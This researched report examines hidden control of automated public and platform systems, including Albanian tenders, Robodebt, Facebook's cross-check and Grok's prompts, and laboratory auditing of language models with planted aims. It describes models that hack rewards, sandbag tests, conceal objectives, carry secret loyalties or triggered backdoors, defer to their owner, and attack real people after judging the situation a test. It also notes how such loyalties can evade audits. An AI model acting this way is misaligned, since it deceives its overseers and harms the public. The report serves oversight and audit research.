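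The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which answers to the prime minister, built Diella and runs the portal. On 16 December 2025, three months after the announcement, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and her deputy. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that prosecutors suspected both women of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

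The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), a commentary by fierce critics of Rama, summarises the prosecutors' file. The group allegedly wrote entry conditions that excluded unwanted bidders, found reasons to disqualify the rest, and inflated the budgets. It also allegedly marked some contracts "classified" so that the agency could reject anyone without a security clearance. The group allegedly used force to stop appeals by losing firms. An IT businessman told investigators that a man wearing their own bureau's uniform had handcuffed him, and that his kidnappers then showed him a list of seven tenders and ordered him to withdraw his complaints.

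An automated evaluator that nobody could bribe would not have stopped a scheme like this. Suppose five firms bid for a contract, and the published conditions require a clearance that only one of them has. The evaluator rejects the other four and awards the contract to the fifth, at any price under the ceiling. If the prosecutors are right, the group controlled the conditions and the ceiling before the bids came in, and the appeals afterwards. Rama announced that he would hand Diella the evaluation of bids, which was the step the group least needed to corrupt. His newer plan also covers specifications and ceilings, but somebody will have to write Diella's instructions for those.

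Official statistics would not have revealed the scheme either. In the same November speech, Rama pointed out that tenders without competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4%, and that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But prosecutors accuse three businessmen of helping the group through false invoices and sham participation in tenders, and a tender with a sham rival still counts as competitive. Profits might have been a better clue, since Tirana Times noted that firms that won the agency's contracts kept an unusually large share of their revenue.

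Prosecutors reached the agency through apparently unrelated police files going back to 2023, on smuggling, an Italian drugs case and a kidnapping. One of the suspects had also filmed meetings in his own office, and investigators reportedly found 130 recordings.

No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had indicted none of them. Police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors call one of the group's leaders, on 26 August, after he had spent eight months in hiding, according to *BIRN* (2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* and Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* report that by October the former director was no longer under house arrest but had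 to report to the prosecutors. The inquiry was still growing on 10 November. Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reports that investigators had traced payments from companies linked to Agasi to a German business allegedly connected to a brother of Albania's former intelligence chief. They suspect the money bought information and support for Agasi.

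If the accusations are true, a small hidden group steered a public procedure for its own profit through officials, paperwork and threats in the agency responsible for the state's software. This is evidence about the people who would run an automated system, not about the system itself.

### Robodebt

When the Australian government announced its Robodebt scheme in 2015, it said that it aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits and expected to save more than a billion dollars. It was much less open about whether the method was legal.

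A claimant's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office could supply only her annual income. The software divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the second half. The software would treat her income as A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and record A$13,000 as concealed. The government would then claim that she owed it money unless she could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

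Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging of this kind was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later omitted their advice. In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the time of the proposal and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that officials had set out to mislead the ombudsman who examined the scheme in 2017.

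The department also kept the question quiet without lying about it. Some claimants appealed to a tribunal, and from 2017 several of its members ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department did not appeal them, since an appeal would have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone. Claimants who won got their money back, but the department kept sending the letters to people who had never heard of these cases.

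Deanna Amato, a claimant, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. Most of the officials who had known about that advice were not publicly named until the commission's hearings three years later.

The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", but its report describes no list of protected people and no group that the calculation was meant to enrich. Ministers got their savings and some officials protected their careers. Robodebt was therefore a scheme with an open aim and a concealed legal defect. It is relevant to hidden elites mainly because it shows that a government department was able to hide a fatal legal objection from the public for years, even though hundreds of thousands of people held the evidence.

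### England's exam formula

When England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, publicly instructed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to grade their pupils and rank them within each subject. It then calculated what share of a school's entrants in a subject should receive each grade:

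share = C + r(q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years, q is the share of this year's group predicted to get it, and p is the share of the previous groups predicted to have got it. Ofqual made both predictions from pupils' earlier exam results, using national data. r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose 10% of a school's pupils used to get an A in history. The prediction is 25% for this year's pupils and was 20% for their predecessors, and Ofqual has everyone's earlier results, so r is 1. The formula gives 10 + (25 − 20), or 15%. In a class of 20, the top three pupils in the teacher's ranking get an A, leaving aside some later national adjustments. If the teacher had given eight pupils an A, the other five get a lower grade, whatever they might have achieved in an exam.

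The method makes little sense for a class of three, because the results of a few former pupils are almost no guide to how the next ones will do. So Ofqual let teachers' grades stand where a school had about five entrants or fewer, and gave them partial weight where it had up to about 15. Nationally, teachers' grades were generous and would have put about 38% of entries at A or A*, the top two grades, compared with about 25% the year before. Small classes were more common in private schools, so their pupils benefited more from these higher grades.

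Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, by 2 points in state comprehensives and by only 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. The colleges have a stronger grievance than the comprehensives, although newspapers focused on the gap between comprehensives and private schools. Private schools had started from about 44% and comprehensives from about 20%, so both rose by roughly a tenth.

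The government abandoned the formula after four days and gave pupils their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. It could hardly have kept the formula much longer, because Ofqual had published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day and pupils could ask their schools what grade the teacher had given. Ofqual had been less open beforehand. In the spring the Royal Statistical Society proposed two independent experts to advise it, but they would not sign a confidentiality agreement that could have kept them from commenting for years.

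The small-class rule gave an advantage to private schools, which educate much of the country's elite, but no evidence has emerged that anyone intended this. A group that did intend it could have defended the same rule with the same statistics. As with the housing council's points for "essential administration", only the drafts could settle whether the advantage was intended, by showing who proposed the cut-off of five, what alternatives Ofqual's staff tested, and whether they knew which schools gained from each.

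### Facebook's protected users

Facebook's cross-check programme is the clearest documented example of an exemption list in a large automated system. The company normally took down an ordinary user's post when software or a moderator flagged it as breaking the rules. Posts by users on the list stayed up until more senior staff had reviewed them, and a smaller number of users were completely immune from some penalties.

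In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal revealed the extent of Facebook's cross-check program, which shielded some users from its normal moderation. The newspaper used internal files that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. In 2020 the program covered at least 5.8 million people, about 0.2% of Facebook's users, including politicians, celebrities and journalists. In one case a famous footballer posted intimate pictures of a woman without her consent, and 56 million people saw them before Facebook removed the post. "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly," Facebook employees had already written in an internal review in 2019.

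Facebook described cross-check in a public statement in July 2018, after a television documentary, as a second check to avoid mistakes on prominent pages, and insisted that the company removed content "no matter who posts it". The statement did not disclose that millions of people were on the list, or that some of them could break the rules with impunity. The leak came a little over three years later. The company was also evasive with its Oversight Board, the outside panel it pays to review its moderation. It told the board that cross-check affected only "a small number of decisions", and the board later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

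In December 2022 the board published an opinion on the programme. Cross-check was meant to solve a real problem. The company, by then called Meta, was taking action against posts about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily, and wrongly deleting a head of government's flood warning does more harm than deleting a holiday picture. But the board concluded that the programme served business concerns more directly than human rights, although human rights were Meta's stated reason for it. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, long enough for harmful posts to do much of their damage, and one took 222 days.

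Meta agreed to adopt most of the board's 32 recommendations at least in part. It refused to publicly label the accounts of politicians and business partners on the list, so the public knows far more about how the exemption works than about who has it.

People at Facebook chose these users and put them on a list, whereas the exam formula benefited some people only as a side effect. A black-box audit with invented accounts would have missed the list, just as it missed the code in the housing office. Outsiders sometimes noticed a celebrity breaking the rules without penalty, as they noticed well-fed officials in the Soviet Union, but they could not tell whether this was a policy or an oversight.

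### Elon Musk's posts on X

On 12 February 2023, during the Super Bowl, President Biden and Elon Musk both posted support for the same team on Twitter, which Musk had bought the previous autumn and later renamed X. Biden's post attracted about three times as many views. Two days later the newsletter Platformer reported, from interviews with employees and internal messages, that about 80 engineers had worked through the night to address Musk's complaint that too few people were seeing his posts. According to Platformer, they changed the ranking software to multiply the score of his posts by 1,000.

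Many users had already noticed that their feeds were full of Musk's posts. Musk called the Platformer article bogus, blamed a disgruntled employee, and said engineers had fixed technical faults that stopped his posts from reaching his own followers. Both accounts could be partly true. Such faults do occur, and fixing them would also have increased his reach, but repairs alone would not easily explain why people who did not follow him saw so many of his posts.

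At the end of March the company published much of its ranking code, which contained a label that identified posts by Musk, alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Engineers said the labels existed only to measure how changes affected different groups, and quickly deleted them. The published code had no multiplier attached to Musk's label. That fits the engineers' account, but the company could also have removed a multiplier in the six weeks since February or kept one in unpublished code.

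A later statistical study by two Australian researchers, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, used public data on Musk's posts in 2024. It found that engagement jumped around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. Views rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, more than for the other prominent accounts in the comparison. But a gunman tried to kill Trump the same day, and Musk suddenly became a major figure in the campaign. Public interest in him would have grown however the platform ranked his posts, and outsiders cannot tell from view counts how much of the rise came from the software.

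In January 2026 X published the code of a newer ranking system, in which a trained model replaces nearly all of the engineers' handwritten rules. This code is a weaker source for detecting favoritism, because a programmer would notice a line multiplying one man's score by 1,000 but would find no such line if the model had learned to rank his posts highly. The following month French police searched X's Paris offices in a criminal inquiry that had begun a year earlier with complaints about bias in the company's algorithms.

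If Platformer's report is accurate, the only person favoured was the owner, who had ordered it himself. The case came out in only two days because his face appeared on millions of screens. Reporters might never have noticed a 20% boost for a few obscure allies.

### Grok's instructions and its owner's opinions

Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X and elsewhere. Users found several problems with Grok during 2025, three of which are relevant to hidden control.

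In February some users got Grok to display its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI executive, confirmed that the instruction had been there. He said an employee who had recently joined from a competitor had added it without asking, and that the company had removed it. The instruction gave two named people special protection in a product that Musk advertised as maximally truth-seeking. Whether or not the employee's superiors knew, the incident shows how easily someone can add such an instruction to a working system.

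For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about subjects such as baseball and software by bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. California time to direct a specific answer on a political topic, in breach of its policies. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the system around the clock.

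The change was easy to notice because the instruction also affected answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. Had it applied only to questions about South Africa, users would have taken the answers for one more opinion in a heated argument. Publishing prompts is an improvement because anyone can now compare dated versions. The New York Times did so later that year by putting a set of political questions to Grok under successive prompts. It found that the answers to more than half had moved to the right by July, in some cases soon after Musk had complained about a particular reply. But the company chooses whether to publish its prompts, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

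In the third case, the model may have consulted its owner's views without being instructed to. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Within a day, users who asked for its opinion on divisive subjects saw that it first searched X for what Musk had written. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. According to the record of its steps, Grok searched only Musk's account, then answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that called for such a search. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

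xAI's explanation a few days later was almost the same. When someone asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for the views of xAI or Musk in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Willison's inspection gives this account some independent support, at least on the point that no visible instruction caused the behavior. It cannot rule out training that rewarded agreement with Musk, because xAI does not publish its training data. The new line in the prompt instructs the model not to act on the tendency but does not remove it. In November 2025, Grok was ranking Musk above leading athletes for fitness, among other compliments. Musk said users had manipulated it with their questions.

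The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* refers to a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The abstract names neither the model nor the individual, but the description fits Grok and Musk. Grok's behavior was only partly a secret loyalty. It was unannounced, but any user who opened the record of the model's steps could see it, and if xAI's explanation is correct, nobody had put it there on purpose. A model trained to answer with Musk's views could have done so without looking them up, and Willison would have seen a one-word answer with nothing suspicious before it.

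In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. The 2025 incidents involved public versions of Grok, so they are not evidence that the Pentagon's version favours anybody, but they give the officials who bought it good reason to ask xAI for the training records as well as the prompt.

### The cases together

| Case | Who set the objective | How they presented it | What hid the problem | What exposed it, and when | Favour to an elite? |
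|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian tenders | Allegedly agency heads and businessmen | Open competition | Tailored conditions, "classified" labels, threats | Police files; about two years after the earliest of them | Yes, if prosecutors are right; no AI involved |
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Recovery of overpayments | Withheld legal advice, unpublished rulings | A court case; five years after the first advice | No |
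| Exam formula | Education secretary and Ofqual | Fair replacement for exams | Little; full details came late | The results; four days | As a side effect |
| Cross-check | Facebook's management | One set of rules for all, with a second check for mistakes | Confidential list, vague public statements | Leaked files; three years after the 2018 statement | Yes |
| Musk's posts on X | Reportedly Musk | Ranking by relevance | Private code | Employees and crowded feeds; two days | Yes, for one man, if the report is right |
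| Grok's prompts | An employee in February, an unnamed person in May | Truth-seeking answers | Private prompts | Users; hours to days | An undisclosed aim; in February also protection for two men |
| Grok's searches | Nobody, according to xAI | The model's own view | Unpublished training data | Users reading its steps; one day | Deference to its owner, perhaps accidental |

None of these cases came to light through a routine audit. Police, a litigant, an employee with copied files, and users who noticed odd results exposed them, and in several cases the people in charge had been careless. These cases don't establish that hidden control is usually clumsy or soon discovered.

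The table cannot show that most concealed arrangements are clumsy, because careful ones are less likely to be exposed and listed. In a hypothetical set of 100 hidden arrangements, 50 are clumsy and 50 careful. Over five years, each clumsy one has an 80% chance of exposure and each careful one 4%, so 40 clumsy arrangements and two careful ones would be expected to be exposed. Commentators who looked only at the exposed cases would conclude that 95% of such schemes are clumsy, although 48 of the 58 still hidden would be careful.

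The durations in the table are similarly misleading, because averages over exposed cases leave out those still hidden, which tend to last longer. If a ministry began concealing something in 2024 and did so for as long as Australian officials concealed their legal advice, the public would not learn of it until 2029. Governments have not used modern language models long enough for a case concealed for that long to have come to light.

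The table contains no government AI that secretly served an elite. Such systems may be rare or may not exist yet, since most official uses of AI are recent and many are routine. They may also exist in places where no whistleblower like Frances Haugen works and no journalist can publish. The seven exposed cases are compatible with either possibility, so learning that Facebook kept a list of users who got special treatment should not make someone who already thought hidden control was common more confident.

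A better estimate of the number of hidden exemptions would need investigators who search independently. If two teams examined the same thousand systems and each found 20 exemptions, with ten in common, each team would have found half of what the other did. That suggests that each finds about half of what exists and that there are around 40 in all. This estimate would still be too low if both teams missed some exemptions for the same reason, for instance because neither was allowed to see the training data.

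## Laboratory tests of hidden objectives in AI models

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how many hidden aims an audit misses, because they put the aims there themselves. Nobody can do this for a ministry or a social media company. The usual experiment is an auditing game. One team trains a language model to pursue an undisclosed aim and checks that it does so. Other teams have a limited time to work out what the aim is. Some may only question the model, while others may also study its training data or the numbers inside it. The organisers then compare the teams' reports with the actual aim.

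### Four teams and one hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known auditing game in March 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue "reward hacking" and to conceal that aim. Software often grades a model's answers during training, and a model that hacks its reward produces whatever the grader overrates instead of what the user needs.

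*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank FAI, adds that most outside auditors have no better access than the fourth team.

The result is only limited evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without the weights. The comparison also does not show whether an auditor who can get only one should ask for the weights or the data. And the model's aim benefited nobody in particular, while an auditor might notice odd answers to all sorts of people much sooner than special treatment for 500 of them.

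### A team that tried to fool the auditors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set its auditors a harder problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models "sandbagged", meaning they did worse on tests than they could. Governments and developers use such tests to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a sandbagging model could be released with too few safeguards.

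A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of about the same size had 160 person-hours to classify the models. It read transcripts, asked its own questions and used probes, which are simple statistical tests on the numbers a model produces as it works. The blue team correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

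The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, and the team caught the one it had missed. But this training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team's final score was two out of five, slightly below chance.

The game included only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so it is too small to establish a reliable detection rate. It still resembles concealed control more closely than most such experiments do, because the red team acted as a developer trying to deceive evaluators. The false accusations are as worrying as the miss, since a national auditor who wrongly accused three honest ministries would have trouble persuading anyone about a fourth.

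### Auditing agents

Human teams are expensive, and they can play each game only once because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore built auditing agents, language models that question another model, run tests on it and report what they suspect. One of the agents in Bricken, Wang and colleagues' *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a person working with an agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. This was an easy test, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

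AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, which range from flattering everybody to subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained all the models not to admit their behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each run it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

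| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last two tools hurt the agent's performance by sending it after false leads. Models with the "honesty" adjustment, for example, often admitted to faults they did not have. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a real system would usually not know which group the system resembled.

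One of the 14 behaviours resembles the housing office's secret code. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. Another tool had the model write messages as if it were the user. Many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor at the housing office might similarly have the system generate typical applications and look for a code that no real form contains.

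Black-box audits seem to rely heavily on models revealing their hidden objectives in what they write. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. The bias sometimes appeared in the reasoning these models wrote out before answering. The more often it appeared in a model's reasoning, the more often a black-box audit found it, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). A visible record of Grok's steps also revealed its deference to its owner.

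### Loyalty, slant and trigger

Unlike flattery and reward hacking, a secret loyalty serves a hidden group. Kwon and colleagues define the term in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally made it advance the interests of a specific principal, such as a state, a company or one executive, and the people who operate, audit and use it do not know. A model that follows published instructions to favour its maker does not qualify, because its loyalty is open.

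Secret loyalties vary in how often the model acts on them and how much it decides for itself. A housing model with a narrow loyalty might add 20 points to any file with a certain code. An assistant with a broad loyalty that drafts rules, shortlists contractors and answers complaints would look for ways to help the deputy mayor in every task and choose the means itself. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers have built narrow versions, but leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones, which the most ambitious coup scenarios require. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, thought that models could not yet scheme for someone in this way but might soon be able to.

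Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological slant the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests find it fairly easily. If someone asks a slanted model about taxes in a hundred different ways, most of the answers will lean in the same direction. Loyalty to a particular person is different from a slant towards certain opinions. If a model consistently writes kinder briefings about one of two ministers who hold identical views, ideology cannot explain the difference.

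A fixed trigger ties a particular signal to a particular action. FAI gives the example of a 2024 experiment with models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Whoever plants such a trigger chooses both the signal and the action in advance. With a broad loyalty they choose only the goal, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, and the model judges when and how to serve it. Some detection methods search for an unusually small change to the input that flips the model's output. A broad loyalty may leave no such shortcut to find. (The categories overlap, since Kwon and colleagues also count a favour that depends on a trigger as a loyalty, of the narrow kind.)

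Defenders have one advantage in looking for a hidden loyalty, because they can list whom it might serve. Almost anything could be a trigger, but only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals have the means and motive to make a model loyal to them. An auditor can compare how the model treats each of them with how it treats similar people or organisations, much as Chen and Kung compared neighbouring plots of land. This should work better for a president than for a deputy mayor's cousins, because the auditor won't have heard of the cousins.

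Lamerton and Roger found, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, that a loyalty which applies only under narrow conditions can escape black-box tests.

Kwon and colleagues propose five lines of research:

- building models with known loyalties, broad as well as narrow, for others to study
- trying existing detection methods on them
- finding out which attacks are practical outside a laboratory
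- checking whether an attacker could also compromise the software that monitors a model
- learning to find and remove a loyalty after training, even without knowing what activates it

They also want developers to restrict access to the training process, including for their own executives. Including executives makes sense because an ordinary security team is least likely to investigate its own bosses.

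### Models that recognise a test

Questioning a model is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI's tests of unreleased models indicated that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

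Newer models also recognise more often that they are being tested, though a model can do so without acting any differently. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals to try to measure whether this awareness affected its behaviour. A judge model classified 43% of the transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, and without that information nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

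Anthropic's 43% figure covers only tests. A model that suspected it was being tested just as often in everyday use could not tell the two apart, and if it behaved well whenever it was suspicious, it would rarely help its principal. The danger is a model that is suspicious during tests but not in everyday use, so an auditor would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in everyday use.

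In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss such behaviour just because the model took the situation for a simulation.

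Outcome audits largely avoid the problem, because they examine decisions that the system has already made about actual applicants.

### What access to data and internals adds

Training data can reveal an aim that the model's answers do not. Lamerton and Roger could identify the harmful training examples even when these made up a small part of the data. An auditor who can only question the model cannot do this. But reading the data is not enough, because examples that influence a model's behaviour can look innocent. An auditor would also have to know that the files she received were complete and were the ones the developer used. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of a model's training data and its sources. For a government model, those records should include any final round of training inside a ministry.

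The numbers inside a model might show whether it treats one person or organisation as special when it chooses what to do. But a model that works for a government needs to know a great deal about the prime minister anyway, and this knowledge may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for actions that a model considers and rejects. A loyal model that doesn't act because the risk is too high has still had to consider its principal's interests, which may leave a trace.

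Tools that examine a model's internals have had mixed results so far. In AISI's game, the probes correctly flagged one sandbagger and did better than the black-box methods, but they also flagged harmless models. On the AuditBench models with the weaker training against confession, such tools raised the auditing agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group and made almost no difference in the other. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes that activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, have not given auditing agents clear gains.

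Black-box tools came out ahead in AuditBench, but the only team to fail in Marks's game was the one limited to queries. The two experiments gave their auditors different access. The AuditBench agent never saw any training data, which the successful teams in Marks's game had. Its best black-box tool also did something an ordinary chat window does not allow, which gave it more access than most outside auditors get. Yet the agent never used the simple version of that tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Stronger agents could make better use of a model's internals. For now, an auditor who had to choose might do better to ask for the training data, though neither experiment tested that choice.

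### From planted aims to government systems

Researchers had deliberately altered every model in these games and benchmarks. None of the teams examined a system that a government was using, so their results are not evidence for or against planted loyalties in such systems.

It is also unclear how well the methods would work on an aim that the investigators' colleagues had not planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, specialised training changes a small part of a model in ways that may be easy to find, whereas an aim that developed throughout training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a model trained directly to deceive may be harder to catch than one that picked up the habit by accident. The published detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for real cases.

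An auditor would face a difficult judgment even with an accurate rate. Suppose that 10 of a government's 1,000 models secretly serve someone, and that an audit catches 58% of those, the best figure from AuditBench. Suppose also that it wrongly accuses 10% of the others. AuditBench has no figure for false accusations because every model in it had something to find, but 10% is low compared with three out of three in the AISI game. The audit would correctly accuse about 6 models and wrongly accuse 99, so only one accusation in 18 would be right. A model that passed would have a 0.5% chance of being disloyal, compared with 1% before the audit, so the public would learn very little from a truthful government announcement that it had passed.

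A model audit also covers only the model. In the housing office, a separate file might override the model's finished ranking to give flats to the 500 favoured applicants. The auditor could then study every weight and training example and correctly conclude that the model had no hidden objective.

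## Disclosure rules and the independence of auditors

An auditor can look for that separate file only if she knows the system exists and can demand everything attached to it. Several governments now require some disclosure about official software. Legislators wrote most of these rules to address error, bias and privacy, so whether the rules would help expose a hidden group depends on details such as which questions are on a form and who may leave them blank.

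### Public registers

The Netherlands launched a public register of government algorithms in 2022. Members of parliament had pressed for one after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. According to Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, each entry gives an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data sources and risks. In one entry, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it choose which new care providers to look at first. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025.

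The register's coverage is uneven. In 2024 the Dutch audit office examined 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used (DataGuidance, *Netherlands*, 2024). Only 5% of these systems were in the register (Mark and Morison, *Governing AI Decision-Making*, 2025). The government replied that some systems, such as experiments that affect nobody, do not belong there. By June 2026 Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht, Dordrecht and Alkmaar had published none.

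The figures for the riskiest systems are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 study, organisations rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. The ministries promised to register all their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, and the Dutch government's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* reports that they have done so, registering eight. Some of the 30 may have belonged to bodies outside the ministries' count, and officials may have retired or reclassified others. But the Netherlands Court of Audit had warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, because high-risk systems must meet strict European requirements. The register does not show which explanation is right.

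Dutch law does not require anyone to register algorithms. In June 2025, officials advised that a legal duty would slow the work and require a costly supervisor (Dutch government briefing note, 2025). Ministers decided against imposing the duty for the time being, but they asked the government's internal auditors to check the entries for quality and completeness. There is reason to check, since one Amsterdam entry leaves the impact assessment field empty. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest municipalities for documents about their algorithms, only Nijmegen met the four-week legal deadline (Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025)).

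The imaginary housing office could publish an accurate entry in such a register, stating that the software ranks applicants by need, citing the council's decision and listing the factors. It would not have to name the person who set the cut-off at 70, or mention the code and the 400 flats that go to people who carry it. The register therefore shows that a system exists and what its operators say it is for. It still gives auditors a list of systems to pick from at random, and it records a description that officials may later have to defend.

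Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, although 37% of the 87 bodies that answered an earlier National Audit Office survey had said they were already using AI. Mark and Morison call the register a small repository of fairly basic information. The form has fields for the job title of the senior official responsible for each tool and for any outside supplier. An investigator would therefore have somebody to question about the tool's objective, though the official may have inherited it from a predecessor.

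### Telling the people concerned

A citizen may also want to know whether software played a part in her own case. Dutch agencies use automated risk selection to choose which files an employee should examine, often to look for fraud. The data protection authority advises agencies to mention this when a decision follows. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the agencies interviewed for a government study do not mention it in their decisions, although some are working on it. The researchers also suspected that some agencies use risk-selection tools without recognising them as such.

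Even perfect notification would miss the president's 50 friendly companies from an earlier section. The tax office would write only to the companies that its software had picked for inspection, so the 50 would receive no letter and would have little reason to complain.

An auditor needs a record of whom the software passed over. The Dutch agencies said they neither keep nor share the results of risk selection. This protects people from carrying a suspicious score from one office to another, but it also destroys the evidence an outcome audit would use. An agency could protect people's privacy and still allow an audit by sealing the results for a few years and letting only an outside auditor open them.

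### The European Union's AI Act

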